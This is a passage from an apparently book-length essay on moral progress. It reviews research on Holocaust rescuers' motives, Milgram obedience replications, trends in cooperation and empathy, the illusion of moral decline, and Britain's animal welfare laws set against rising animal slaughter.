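The largest study of rescuers' motives is *The Altruistic Personality* (1988) by Samuel and Pearl Oliner. Samuel Oliner was a sociologist who had survived as a boy because a Polish peasant woman helped him. The Oliners and their colleagues interviewed 406 rescuers from several countries, 150 survivors, and 126 people who had not rescued anyone but resembled the rescuers in age, sex, education and where they had lived. Fifty-three of the 126 said they had nevertheless done something to help Jews or the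 resistance, so the two groups were not entirely distinct.

Both groups had known what was happening to the Jews. Rescuers remembered closer families, and parents who explained why something was wrong instead of simply punishing it. They felt more responsible for other people and more affected by their pain. When describing the values their parents taught them, 39% of rescuers mentioned duties to all human beings, compared with 13% of the others. The Oliners named this combination of close attachment and wide concern *extensivity*. It is partly acquired character and partly recognition of who matters.

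Not all rescuers acted out of personal concern for the victim. The Oliners concluded that about half began helping Jews because a group they belonged to, such as a church or a resistance network, expected it of them. Over a third responded directly to someone's suffering, and only about a tenth acted on a principle they had worked out for themselves.

Nechama Tec, a sociologist who had survived in hiding, found different traits in her study of 189 Polish rescuers, *When Light Pierced the Darkness* (1986). Class, politics and religion predicted little about who became a rescuer. The rescuers shared an independence from the opinions of those around them and a long habit of helping people in need. This habit is good evidence of character because it formed before the war and was directed at many kinds of people.

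The political scientist Kristen Monroe put recognition first. In *The Heart of Altruism* (1996) she compared long interviews with rescuers, philanthropists, people who had saved a life in an emergency, and self-interested entrepreneurs. Religion, education and upbringing did not reliably distinguish these groups. The rescuers saw themselves as part of a common humanity, and many said this left them no choice but to help. In a later book she compared a Dutch rescuer with his cousin, who had helped nobody. Rescuers tended to say they could not have acted otherwise, while bystanders said there was nothing they could have done. The difference is partly in what people believed they had the power to do, which is separate from how kind they were and from whom they thought mattered.

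Interviews decades later cannot show what these people were like in 1942. Someone who has saved a life and been honoured for it by a museum may come to think of herself as a person who cares about all humanity, and may remember her parents in a way that fits that view. People who did nothing have reasons to remember being unable to help. The Oliners' sample also left out rescuers who took money and most of those whom the Germans caught and killed. Yad Vashem honours only those who acted without payment, so the people on its list unsurprisingly have unselfish motives.

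### The effect of being asked

About two-thirds of the rescuers the Oliners studied first helped because somebody asked them to. The sociologists Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalysed the data in "The Importance of Being Asked" (2000) and found that being asked was one of the strongest predictors of rescue, even after they allowed for personal traits. About 96% of the people in the sample who were asked to help agreed.

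The 96% figure does not show how likely Europeans in general were to hide a Jew who asked for help, because the Oliners sought out rescuers, who made up three-quarters of their non-Jewish sample. Imagine a town of 10,000 people in which Jews ask 100 for help and 20 agree, while ten others help without being asked. A researcher later interviews all 30 rescuers and ten randomly chosen people from the 9,970 who did not help. Probably none of those ten will be among the 80 who refused. Everyone in the sample who had been asked would then have agreed, even though four out of five people asked in the town refused. Many Holocaust survivors described being turned away.

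The finding that requests mattered is safer, because this kind of sampling doesn't undermine it. In the imaginary town, 20% of those who received a request helped, compared with 0.1% of the rest. But character may still explain part of that gap. Fugitives and their friends risked their lives if they approached the wrong person, so they chose people they expected to say yes, such as those known for their kindness.

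Comparisons between places are less open to this objection. More than 7,000 of Denmark's roughly 7,800 Jews escaped to neutral Sweden in October 1943, most of them in fishing boats. In the Netherlands, the Germans murdered about three-quarters of the country's 140,000 Jews. A difference in kindness between Danes and the Dutch is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A German official had warned the Danes in advance, the crossing took only hours, and many local police ignored the escapes. A Dutch family that hid someone had to feed that person in secret for two years or more.

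The political scientist Robert Braun found large differences in how likely people were to protect Jews, even within the Netherlands. Both Catholics and Protestants were more likely to do so in districts where they were the minority. Catholic teaching was the same everywhere, so doctrine cannot explain these differences. Braun thinks that local minorities felt more sympathy for another threatened minority, and that their close, separate networks made it easier to keep rescues secret.

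### Exceptional altruists today

Researchers can measure living altruists with standard tests instead of relying on memories of the 1940s. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger, 119 *effective altruists* and 176 similar members of the public. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to help where money and effort do the most good. In one questionnaire, participants rated how much moral concern each of a long list of beings deserved, from relatives to strangers, villains and animals. The ratings measured both the width and the depth of their concern.

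| Measure | Organ donors, compared with the public | Effective altruists, compared with the public |
|---|---|---|
| Overall breadth of moral concern | Higher | Higher |
| Belief in helping everyone impartially | Higher | Much higher |
| Concern for friends and family | Same | Lower |
| Importance of preventing harm | Same | Same |
| Importance of fairness | Lower on one of two tests | Lower on both tests |
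| Loyalty to one's group, on one of two tests | Higher | Same |
| Acceptance of harming a few to benefit many | Same | Higher, by about one standard deviation |

Both kinds of altruist extended concern more widely than other people, but neither placed more importance on preventing harm or on fairness. This favours better recognition of who matters over a general improvement in moral values. Law and colleagues suggest caution because almost everybody agrees that harm is bad, which leaves little room for a difference, and because the fairness questions combine equal sharing with rewards for merit.

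The result for effective altruists is also partly circular, because their movement promotes impartial concern. Law and colleagues recruited some of them through Peter Singer's Twitter account. The organ donors are better evidence because they are defined by an act. But they answered the questions after their operations, so donating may have widened their concern.

Breadth of concern also predicted less than one might expect. Effective altruists with broader concern were more likely to choose the more effective of two charities when a real dollar was at stake, but they did not report giving more time or money. If the same was true in wartime, recognising that Jews mattered might have determined whom brave people helped without making anyone brave.

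The organ donors' loyalty may help explain how the Oliners' rescuers could combine close families with concern for strangers. In all three of Law and colleagues' groups, people who valued loyalty to their group tended to support helping distant strangers, while those who put family first were less willing to do so. In their review of Buchanan and Powell's book, Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly complain that it contrasts inclusion too starkly with local attachment. These findings support that criticism, as do the cases of rescuers who began helping Jews because their church expected it.

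Opportunity explains much of the difference between Denmark and the Netherlands, and it often decided whether a kind person became a rescuer. It does not explain why some people agreed to a request that could get them killed while others on the same street refused. Concern for people outside their own group probably explains some of these decisions, but not all. In August 1942 the Catholic writer Zofia Kossak-Szczucka published an illegal leaflet in Warsaw that described the Jews as enemies of Poland but called any Christian who stayed silent about their murder an accomplice. She then helped found a secret network that hid Jews and supplied them with money and false papers. She plainly thought Jews could be wronged, but she had little affection for them, and she must have acted mostly from conscience and courage.

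## Obedience, cooperation and empathy measured decades apart

Historians can only infer the character of people who died centuries ago from their actions, but psychologists have run standard tests long enough to compare generations. If character has improved since the middle of the twentieth century, people tested recently should have done better than those who took the same test decades earlier, since both groups faced much the same choice.

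In most of these tests, participants can hurt or help another volunteer or a fellow student, whose moral standing nobody questions, so the recognition account has little to explain. In the first section's calculation, w is close to 1, so a change in conduct must come from people's general concern for others (c) or from what they give up by acting well (k).

### Milgram's experiment in 1961 and 2006

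In the summer of 1961 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, advertised in a local newspaper for volunteers for a study of memory. Each volunteer met two men who were playing parts, an experimenter and a supposed fellow volunteer. Alan Elms, Milgram's assistant that summer, recalls in *Obedience Lite* (2009) that the experimenter was really a high school teacher and the other man a railway accountant. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner", who sat in another room with an electrode on his wrist. Whenever the learner made a mistake, the teacher had to press the next of thirty switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The learner received no shocks, but the teacher heard his recorded protests through the wall. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on.

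In the version later researchers have used for comparison, at 150 volts the learner complained about his heart and demanded to be let out. Later he screamed, and eventually he stopped answering. Of the 40 men in this version, 26 went all the way to 450 volts.

Ethics committees would not allow Milgram's experiment today, and for decades almost nobody tried to repeat it. Jerry Burger got around the problem by ending the session just after 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be released but before the screaming starts. In Milgram's version, 33 of the 40 men went on after that demand, and 26 of those 33 (79%) continued to the end. What people did at that point was therefore a fair guide to what they would have done later.

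In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) reports sessions he ran in 2006 with 70 adults, 40 of them in the condition that matched Milgram's. Those 40 were 18 men and 22 women, whereas Milgram had tested only men. Burger excluded people who knew about the original experiment and anyone who seemed likely to find the session too stressful. Of the 40, 28 (70%) were ready to go on after the learner's protest, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's group. If 79% of those 28 had then continued to the end, as in Milgram's group, about 55% of the 40 would have reached 450 volts, compared with Milgram's 65%.

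With so few people, a gap of 12.5 percentage points could easily be chance. Its standard error is

√(0.825 × 0.175 / 40 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 40) ≈ 0.094

or 9.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −6 to +31. Obedience may have risen a little between 1961 and 2006, stayed the same, or fallen by as much as 31 points. To detect a true difference of 12.5 points reliably, each group would need about 180 people. Textbooks often cite Burger's study as proof that people have not changed, but it cannot show that any more than it can show that they have improved.

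The psychologist Jean Twenge thought obedience might well be falling. Among men alone, the share who refused to go on nearly doubled, from 17.5% to 33%. She compared the size of this shift to the rise in Americans' weight that doctors call an obesity epidemic. But the 33% is 6 of 18 men, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from −9 to +41 percentage points.

Elms thinks several of Burger's changes to Milgram's procedure made people more obedient. The screening removed volunteers who were easily upset, who might have been the first to refuse. Burger also gave each teacher a sample shock of 15 volts, which Elms calls a slight tickle, instead of Milgram's unpleasant 45, so the machine may have seemed harmless. But Burger told participants three times that they could leave and keep their payment, which should have made refusing easier.

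Elms makes a more interesting objection to Burger's exclusion of people who had heard of Milgram. He had long hoped that Americans would obey less than they did in 1961, partly because so many had learned about the experiment at school or in the press. If people who know how easily an authority can lead them astray resist it better, that would be moral progress through knowledge, and Burger's design could not detect it. Burger had little choice, because someone who recognises the experiment also knows that the shocks are fake.

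Arthur G. Miller, in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram”* (2009), finds the 150-volt limit convincing but would have done far less screening. The screening removed well over half of the volunteers, and each exclusion makes it harder to say whom the remaining 40 represent.

### Obedience in Poland

The newest replications come from Poland. In *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues (2017) used Burger's shortened procedure and concluded that obedience was about as high as in Milgram's original studies. Ginny Smith (2017) reports in *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing* that 90% of the study's 80 participants, aged 18 to 69, pressed the last of the ten switches.

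The Polish team's 90% is the share of participants who pressed the tenth switch. Milgram's 82.5% and Burger's 70% are the shares who were willing to continue after pressing it and hearing the protest. Of Milgram's 40 men, 39 pressed the tenth switch, so the Milgram figure to compare with the Polish 90% is 97.5%.

Later Polish experiments found similar rates. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, 20 participants expected to change places with the learner afterwards, which gave them a selfish reason to be gentle. Even so, 18 of them pressed every switch, compared with 17 of the 20 who expected no reversal. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) had some participants teach the learner before testing him, and found partial support for the idea that this reduces obedience. In the standard role, 36 of 40 pressed all ten switches.

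| Study | People | Pressed the tenth switch | Went on after the protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram, United States, 1961–62 | 40 | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Burger, United States, 2006 | 40 | – | 70% |
| Doliński and colleagues, Poland, 2015 | 80 | 90% | – |
| Grzyb and Dolinski, Poland, published 2025 | 40 | 90% | – |

These studies cannot show whether Poles have changed, because nobody ran the experiment in Poland in 1961. Poland in 2015 and Connecticut in 1961 differ in both place and period, so comparing them cannot isolate change over time. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, three times as many people in the 2015 study refused when the learner was a woman than when the learner was a man. Participants might have given a woman's pain more weight, but only eight people refused in all, and the Polish team drew no conclusion from the difference.

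### What makes people stop

Obedience varied far more with small changes in the setting than it seems to have changed over 45 years. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6% obeyed to the end. The rate depended on such things as how close the teacher was to the learner, how far away the experimenter was, and whether other people urged the teacher to stop. In one version, two actors playing fellow teachers refused to continue, and only 10% of the volunteers went on to 450 volts.

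Burger (2011), in *Alive and well after all these years*, points to features of the procedure that made refusal hard. The shocks increased in small steps, the experimenter claimed responsibility, the situation was unfamiliar, and the brisk pace left no time to think. Burger's own participants often commented aloud during the procedure. Two-thirds of those who stopped early said something showing they felt responsible for the learner, compared with 12% of those who continued.

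All this favours the circumstances account of how people behave in Milgram's laboratory. It doesn't make character irrelevant, since people in the same version behaved very differently. Miller counts 540 people in 16 versions who received orders to shock a protesting victim, and 60% disobeyed at some point. But researchers have had trouble finding traits that distinguish those who disobeyed from those who didn't. Elms invited 20 fully obedient and 20 defiant participants back to Yale for interviews and personality tests, and was disappointed by how little they differed. In Burger's study, people who scored higher on a test of empathic concern hesitated sooner but were no more likely to refuse. If kind people obey about as often as others, obedience might hardly change as people in general become kinder.

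The learner's words seem to have influenced participants more than his apparent suffering. Miller describes Dominic Packer's analysis of eight versions of Milgram's experiment. Participants who disobeyed were most likely to do so at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out. Disobedience did not rise with his later cries of pain. Packer thinks those who stopped had decided that the learner's right to end the experiment overrode the experimenter's orders.

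Disobedience is not always a sign of kindness, either. Twenge thinks a rise in disobedience would fit other changes among Americans, who have also become more assertive and more narcissistic. Similar evidence comes from a test that Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s, in which participants say which of several lines matches another in length after a group of actors has unanimously given a wrong answer. Pacific Standard's *Is America's Personality Changing?* reports that Rod Bond and Peter Smith combined 133 repetitions of the test and found that people had become less likely to go along with the group. Someone who is less easily led may be harder to recruit for a rescue as well as for an atrocity. Many of the rescuers the Oliners studied began by doing what their group expected of them.

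### Cooperation among strangers

Economists and psychologists have collected far more data on *social dilemmas*, situations in which each person gains by being selfish but everyone is better off if all cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people each decide whether to cooperate without knowing what the other will do. In one version, both get 40 points if they cooperate and 20 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the other gets 60 and the cooperator gets less than 20, so each person gets more points by being selfish, whatever the other does.

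A public goods game has the same structure with more players. Suppose four people each receive $10 and can put any of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Players get back only 50 cents for each dollar they contribute. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with $20, but someone who keeps the $10 while the others contribute everything ends up with $25.

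Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, combined 511 American studies from 1956 to 2017, with 63,342 participants. Cooperation rose slightly, by 0.006 a year in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of cooperative to selfish choices. Over 61 years, this multiplies the ratio by about 1.4. Discover Magazine's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing* puts the rise at 38% to 46%, after allowing for differences between the studies.

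That is a small change. The year of a study accounts for only 2% of the variation in results. Letting the players talk to one another raises the log-odds by about 0.54, as much as the trend would in a century. It is also unclear when the rise took place. One fitted curve shows an increase until 1999 and no change afterwards, while a more flexible one shows no significant change in any single period.

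*The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found a steeper rise in 254 Chinese studies with 29,249 participants. The trend was 0.018 a year between 1999 and 2019, so cooperation grew as much in China in 20 years as in the United States in 61. However, the 95% interval for the Chinese trend, 0.002 to 0.035, includes the American figure, so the difference in pace may be due to chance.

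Better recognition of an outgroup is an unlikely explanation for either increase, because most participants were students playing with other students. In the American data, 626 of the 660 estimates came from studies of students. Paul Van Lange, one of the researchers, suggests that people who live among strangers learn to cooperate with them. A defender of the recognition account might say that strangers in general have gained moral weight, but an anonymous student at one's own university was never much of an outsider.

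Wealth is another possible explanation, since richer participants can better afford to lose a few dollars. In the Chinese data, cooperation was higher in years with higher income per person and more city living, university attendance and internet use. But it also rose about as strongly with divorce and the share of people living alone. Anything that grew steadily in China in those years would have correlated with cooperation. And if richer people cooperated because the stakes mattered less to them, people playing for imaginary money should have cooperated much more than people playing for real money, but in the American studies they did not.

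Norms may have changed instead. People often cooperate because they expect others to, but the share of Americans in the General Social Survey who think most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to about a third in recent years. Students may therefore have come to think they should cooperate even with people who might not cooperate in return, which would be a modest improvement in acquired character.

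Changes in how researchers run the games could also have produced the trend. The analysis controlled for the type of game, group size, the proportion of men, and whether players could talk or punish one another, but not for the wording of the instructions, which can matter a great deal. When Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had people play the same prisoner's dilemma under two names, about twice as many cooperated in the "Community Game" as in the "Wall Street Game". If experimenters gradually described the games in friendlier terms, cooperation could have risen by eight points without any change in the players.

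### Empathy among students

Questionnaires on empathy come closer to measuring general concern for others (c), because they ask about people's feelings without naming a group. The most common one, which Mark Davis published around 1980, includes a scale for *empathic concern*, with statements such as "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me", and another for *perspective taking*, the habit of imagining how things look to someone else. Measures of the breadth of moral concern, like the one Law and colleagues gave to organ donors, are too new for comparing generations.

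In 2011 Sara Konrath and colleagues combined 72 samples of American college students, nearly 14,000 people, who had completed Davis's questionnaire between 1979 and 2009. Empathic concern fell most and perspective taking somewhat less, mainly after 2000. By the end, about three-quarters of students rated their own empathic concern lower than the average student had thirty years earlier. The finding received wide attention as proof that young people had become selfish. Konrath and other colleagues later extended the series to 2018 and found that both scores had been rising again since about 2008.

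A fall and recovery in empathy scores within forty years do not look like steady growth or decay of character. The scores also show only how students describe themselves. A student embarrassed to admit tender feelings may score lower and behave just as well. American high school students reported more volunteering while college students' empathy scores were falling, though partly because many schools had begun to require it.

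If the fall in empathy was real, it is a problem for the character account of changing attitudes to gay people. Acceptance grew quickly between 2000 and 2010 and was highest among the young, while students were describing themselves as less sympathetic in general. One would expect this pattern if acceptance came from better recognition or demoralization rather than growing kindness.

### Children who wait longer

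Elias thought that self-restraint had grown over centuries, and for the past fifty years researchers have measured it directly in young children. In the late 1960s the psychologist Walter Mischel began offering children at a Stanford nursery school one treat now, such as a marshmallow, or two if they could wait until an adult came back.

In *Kids These Days!* (2020), John Protzko combined five decades of results from this test and found that children had become better at waiting, by about a fifth of a standard deviation per decade. He had surveyed 260 experts on child development before doing the analysis, and about half predicted a decline while only 16% predicted an improvement. Stephanie Carlson, Mischel and other colleagues had reported in 2018 that American children tested in the 2000s waited on average two minutes longer in a ten-minute test than those tested in the 1960s.

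Children's increased ability to wait for sweets is the clearest improvement in any of these measures, but it need not be a change in moral character, because a child who waits is acting in her own interest. Intelligence test scores rose at about the same pace for much of the twentieth century, and more children now attend preschool, where they practise waiting for things. Sweets are also cheaper and more common than in 1968, so they may be easier to resist.

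How long a child waits also depends on whether the child believes the adult. Celeste Kidd and colleagues showed this in 2013 with an experiment on 28 children. An adult first promised each child better art materials, then either brought them or came back with an apology. The children then took the marshmallow test. Those whose adult had kept the promise waited about twelve minutes on average, and the others about three. If children now wait longer partly because adults are more reliable, the improvement comes from their circumstances as much as from their character.

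### Why people think morality is declining

Most people believe that character is getting worse. In *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert found 177 questions on the subject in surveys of Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said that morality had declined, and they were no more likely to say so in 2019 than in 1949. Surveys in 59 other countries gave much the same result. In one study, Mastroianni and Gilbert asked Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.20 for the year respondents were born, 4.89 for the year they turned 20, and 4.28 for 2020.

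To find out whether people really had become worse, Mastroianni and Gilbert looked for surveys that asked about the present, with questions such as whether respondents had been treated with respect the day before or had let a stranger go ahead of them in line. They found 107 questions, each repeated after at least ten years, that pollsters had asked 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020. The answers stayed level, with the year of the survey explaining less than 0.3% of the variance on average.

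They suggest that the illusion comes from two habits. People pay more attention to bad news about strangers than to good news, so the present looks bad, and their bad memories fade faster than their good ones, so the past looks better than it was. This would explain why participants thought that people they knew personally had improved since 2005. It also fits the finding that participants saw no decline in the decades before they were born, which they could not remember.

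The lack of change in the answers also counts against the view that people have become kinder. But it is weaker evidence of constancy than it seems, because individual answers vary so much that even a sizeable trend explains little of the variance. Suppose the share of people who cooperate rises steadily from 38% to 46%, as in the American games. The variance between years is then 0.08² / 12, or about 0.0005, while the variance between individuals is about 0.24. The year would explain only 0.2% of the variance, so by this standard the rise would count as no change.

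Standards may also have shifted. In 2018 David Levari, Gilbert and colleagues had participants judge a long series of research proposals, some of them unethical. When the unethical ones became rare, participants began to condemn proposals they would have accepted earlier. Similarly, someone in 2020 might expect more courtesy than someone in 1965 before saying that others had treated her with respect. Mastroianni and Gilbert reply that most of their questions were about specific acts, and that the meaning of letting a stranger go first has hardly changed.

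In the same surveys, however, 59% of respondents said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, 51% said the same about people with physical disabilities, and 50% about gay people. The public therefore seems to think that character has declined while recognition has improved. People are probably wrong about character, but their answers show that they readily distinguish it from recognition.

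People believe in decline even when they have a reason to be accurate. In *The belief in a decline in cooperation in the USA and China*, Liu, Spadaro and colleagues (2026) asked 628 Americans and 449 Chinese to estimate how many people would have cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma in various years since 1960. Participants earned a bonus if they came close to the rate in past experiments, Silicon Canals reports. Both groups thought cooperation had fallen, but in the experiments it had risen. If people cooperate partly because they expect others to, this mistake could make them cooperate less.

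### Whether conduct in a laboratory reveals character

Students are convenient to study, but the student population has changed. In the 1950s, American colleges admitted a small, mostly male share of each generation. Most students are now women, and students come from a much wider range of families. A change in students' scores may therefore reflect a change in who goes to college as much as a change in young people generally.

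The tests also began too late to detect any growth of self-restraint behind the long decline in homicide, which had reached its lowest level in western Europe by about 1950. Milgram advertised for subjects in 1961. If people have stayed much the same since then, that is no evidence that they were the same centuries earlier. The American homicide rate roughly doubled between the early 1960s and 1980, during a longer period in which students became slightly more cooperative. This counts against the idea of a single moral character that rises or falls as a whole.

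People who are generous in a laboratory may not be generous elsewhere. Matthias Benz and Stephan Meier compared what students in Zurich gave to charity in an experiment with what they had given in ordinary life, and found a moderate correlation. In a 2019 study, Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez tested people in a range of economic games and then arranged for them to meet someone who needed help or asked for a donation. Behaviour in the games was a poor predictor of how people responded in those encounters.

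Measurements of everyday helpfulness taken years apart are rare. In 2001 and again in 2011, the sociologist Keith Hampton's team left stamped, addressed letters on the ground in American and Canadian cities and counted how many strangers posted. The return rate fell in the United States but not in Canada. Most of the adults in each country were the same people in both years, and upbringing and inborn nature are unlikely to have changed much in only one of the two countries within a decade.

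## Concern for animals and the use of animals

In most of the cases so far, people's regard for a group and their treatment of it improved or worsened together. Animals are an exception. Regard for them has risen in Britain, where crowds once gathered to watch dogs attack a tethered bull and the law now recognises that lobsters can feel. Yet people around the world kill more animals each year than ever before.

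### From bull-baiting to sentience laws

The House of Commons rejected a ban on bull-baiting in 1800 by two votes. William Windham, who led the opposition, argued that gentlemen who hunted and shot for pleasure had no right to take away the sport of the poor. In 1822, Richard Martin, an Irish MP famous for fighting duels, persuaded Parliament to pass its first national law against cruelty to animals. It set a fine of up to £5 for anyone who "wantonly and cruelly" mistreated a horse, a sheep or a cow. Judges decided that the word "cattle" in the law did not include bulls, so baiting stayed legal until 1835.

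Some early campaigners against animal cruelty also worked against slavery. Wilberforce supported the early bills against baiting, and in 1824 he and Buxton helped Martin and others found the society that became the RSPCA. This overlap fits a general growth of kindness better than the recognition of one group at a time. But some opponents of baiting cared more about the gambling and drunkenness that went with it than about the animals. The historian Macaulay joked that the Puritans, who had tried to stop bear-baiting in the seventeenth century, objected more to the spectators' pleasure than to the bear's pain.

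Windham was right about whose behaviour the law would restrict. The 1822 act restrained cab drivers and cattle drovers, while MPs continued to hunt foxes with dogs, which stayed legal in England and Wales until 2005. Later laws have also made exceptions for uses of animals that many people valued.

| Year | What the law did | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1822 | Britain punished cruelty to horses, sheep and cattle | Bulls, dogs and hunted animals |
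| 1835 | Britain banned baiting and cockfighting, and protected dogs | Hunting |
| 1958 | The United States made slaughterhouses that supplied the government stun livestock first | Poultry and religious slaughter |
| 2009 | A European Union treaty called animals "sentient beings" | Religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage |
| 2012 | A European Union ban on bare battery cages for hens took effect | Larger cages with a perch and a nest |
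| 2022 | Britain recognised all vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and their relatives as sentient | Existing practice on farms and fishing boats |

Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have considered animals' welfare, and ministers must reply. When the government added crabs and lobsters to the bill, it assured fishermen and restaurants that nothing would change for them. The act therefore gave legal recognition to more animals without requiring anyone to treat them differently.

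### How many animals people kill and eat

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, about eleven per person, according to United Nations data in Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). The total grew by 1.85% in a year, while the human population grew by 0.87%. This count excludes the male chicks that egg producers kill at birth, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*. It also excludes fish, which governments record by weight. *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* puts the 2023 total at around 1.6 trillion animals, including fish, shrimps and insects, and forecasts 5.9 trillion by 2033, with insects making up most of the increase.

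The average person also eats more meat. Heath (2026), in *People eat six times as much chicken than 65 years ago*, reports that the average supply per person rose from 25 kilograms in 1961 to 47 in 2022. Beef stayed at about nine kilograms, pork doubled to 15, and poultry rose from under three to 17. The growth in poultry greatly increases the number of animals killed, because a cow yields more than a hundred times as much meat as a chicken.

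World totals are a poor test of whether concern changes conduct, however, because much of the growth happened in countries that were escaping poverty. A rich country with long-standing animal welfare laws is a fairer test. Cristina Stewart and colleagues (2021) found that people in Britain ate about 17% less meat in 2019 than in 2008. They ate 20.7 grams less red and processed meat a day and 3.2 grams more white meat, which over a year comes to 7.6 kilograms less and 1.2 kilograms more. If all the lost meat had been pork, and a pig yields 60 kilograms of meat and a chicken 1.5, each person ate about an eighth of a pig less and four-fifths of a chicken more per year. So although people ate less meat, more animals were probably killed to feed them.

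### What people say about farmed animals

Nobody surveyed the British public in 1822, so the evidence that concern has grown since then comes from laws, books and campaigns. Modern surveys find widespread concern. In a 2023 Eurobarometer survey, 84% of respondents in the European Union said their country should protect farmed animals better, compared with 82% in 2015. In the United States, the share of people who told Gallup that animals should have the same rights as people rose from 25% in 2008 to 32% in 2015.

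Some survey answers about animals are hard to believe. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies the moral circle, 49% of Americans favoured a ban on factory farming and 47% a ban on slaughterhouses. Three-quarters said they usually bought products from humanely treated animals, although almost all farmed animals in the country live on factory farms. Only 4% of Americans called themselves vegetarian in 2023, slightly fewer than in 1999. In 2024, about 64% of Denver voters voted against closing the city's one large slaughterhouse.

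### Measuring the breadth of concern

Psychologists now measure how far a person's concern extends with the Moral Expansiveness Scale. *Moral expansiveness short form* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) describes the scale and a shorter version of it. Participants place each of 30 beings and things in one of four zones. Those to whom they feel a personal obligation go in the inner circle and score 3. Those who get moderate concern go in the outer circle and score 2. The fringes score 1, and anything outside the moral boundary scores 0. The total reflects both how many of the 30 a person cares about and how much.

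The short version has ten items, so the highest possible score is 30. Here are two invented respondents.

| Item | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Family member | 3 | 3 |
| Fellow citizen | 2 | 2 |
| Charity worker | 2 | 2 |
| Person with different religious beliefs | 2 | 1 |
| Person with a mental disability | 2 | 1 |
| Murderer | 0 | 0 |
| Dolphin | 1 | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | 2 |
| Old-growth forest | 1 | 1 |
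| Apple tree | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **15** | **15** |

Ann and Ben get the same total, even though Ben has more concern for a fish than for a person of another faith. The total also counts the step from 0 to 1 the same as the step from 2 to 3, although the first brings a being into the moral circle and the second makes its welfare a personal duty.

About 500 Americans took the full or the short version of the scale. The average scores on the full version were, in order: family and friends (2.90), members of one's own group (2.06), people one looks up to (1.90), marginalized people (1.79), outsiders (1.54), the natural environment (1.36), dolphins, chimpanzees and cows (1.30), fish, chickens and bees (1.16), plants (1.05) and villains (0.46). Chickens and fish, which make up most of the animals people eat, belong to a group that scored barely higher than plants such as rose bushes and apple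 trees. An average of 1.16 is close to the fringes, which the instructions define as the place for beings to whom one is "not morally obliged". A typical respondent can therefore place chickens inside the moral circle and still eat them without inconsistency.

In *The developmental origins of moral concern*, Neldner, Crimston and colleagues (2018) adapted the task for 151 children aged four to ten at an Australian science museum. Each child put 24 pictures on a mat with three zones, for things they cared about a lot, a little or not at all. Overall concern did not change with age. Younger children tended to care a lot or not at all, while older ones used the middle zone more and excluded fewer things entirely. Older children also favoured humans over other living things more strongly. Children of all ages preferred pets to animals that people eat, but the gap was smaller among the older ones,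 partly because they cared less about cats.

At the end of the study, the children could give away some of their six stickers to children who might get none. Those who cared more about people gave slightly more stickers, even after controlling for age, but concern for animals and plants did not predict how many they gave. If concern for animals were one expression of general kindness, it should have predicted generosity too.

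Other research suggests that people learn to rank humans far above animals. Matti Wilks and colleagues (2021) asked children and adults whom to save from a sinking boat. Most children aged five to nine chose ten pigs over one person, whereas almost all adults chose one person over a hundred pigs. This finding agrees with the studies of shrinking moral circles that Marshall and colleagues reviewed.

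The concern people report for distant others can change within minutes. In *People Who Identify with All of Humanity Make Less of a Moral Distinction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Chinese volunteers a version of the scale with 18 kinds of people and no animals. For each volunteer, they subtracted the average score for people on the fringes, such as refugees and foreigners, from the average for family and close friends. In two surveys of about 300 people each, this gap was smaller among those who identified more with all humanity (correlations of −0.37 and −0.27). In the first survey, it was smaller because they cared more about people on the fringes, not less about their families.

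In an experiment with 151 people, half looked at a picture of the Earth and read about the human family, while the others looked at a blank white picture and read about it. The average gap was 1.20 in the first group and 1.58 in the second. People's character doesn't improve in the time it takes to read a page, so the change must be in recognition or in what volunteers thought they ought to say after reading the text. The result may not extend to animals, because someone who comes to feel that all human beings are one family may also see a sharper divide between humans and other animals.

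These studies compare people living now, so the differences they find are not evidence of change over centuries. Similarly, differences in height among people today don't show whether average height has risen.

### Equal weight and graded weight

Philosophers who agree that animals have moral standing disagree about how much weight animals' interests should get. Singer gives similar interests equal weight, so a hen's pain matters as much as a human pain of the same intensity and length. But he does not conclude that a hen's life is as valuable as a person's, because death would end a person's plans and hopes, and he thinks a hen has nothing comparable to lose.

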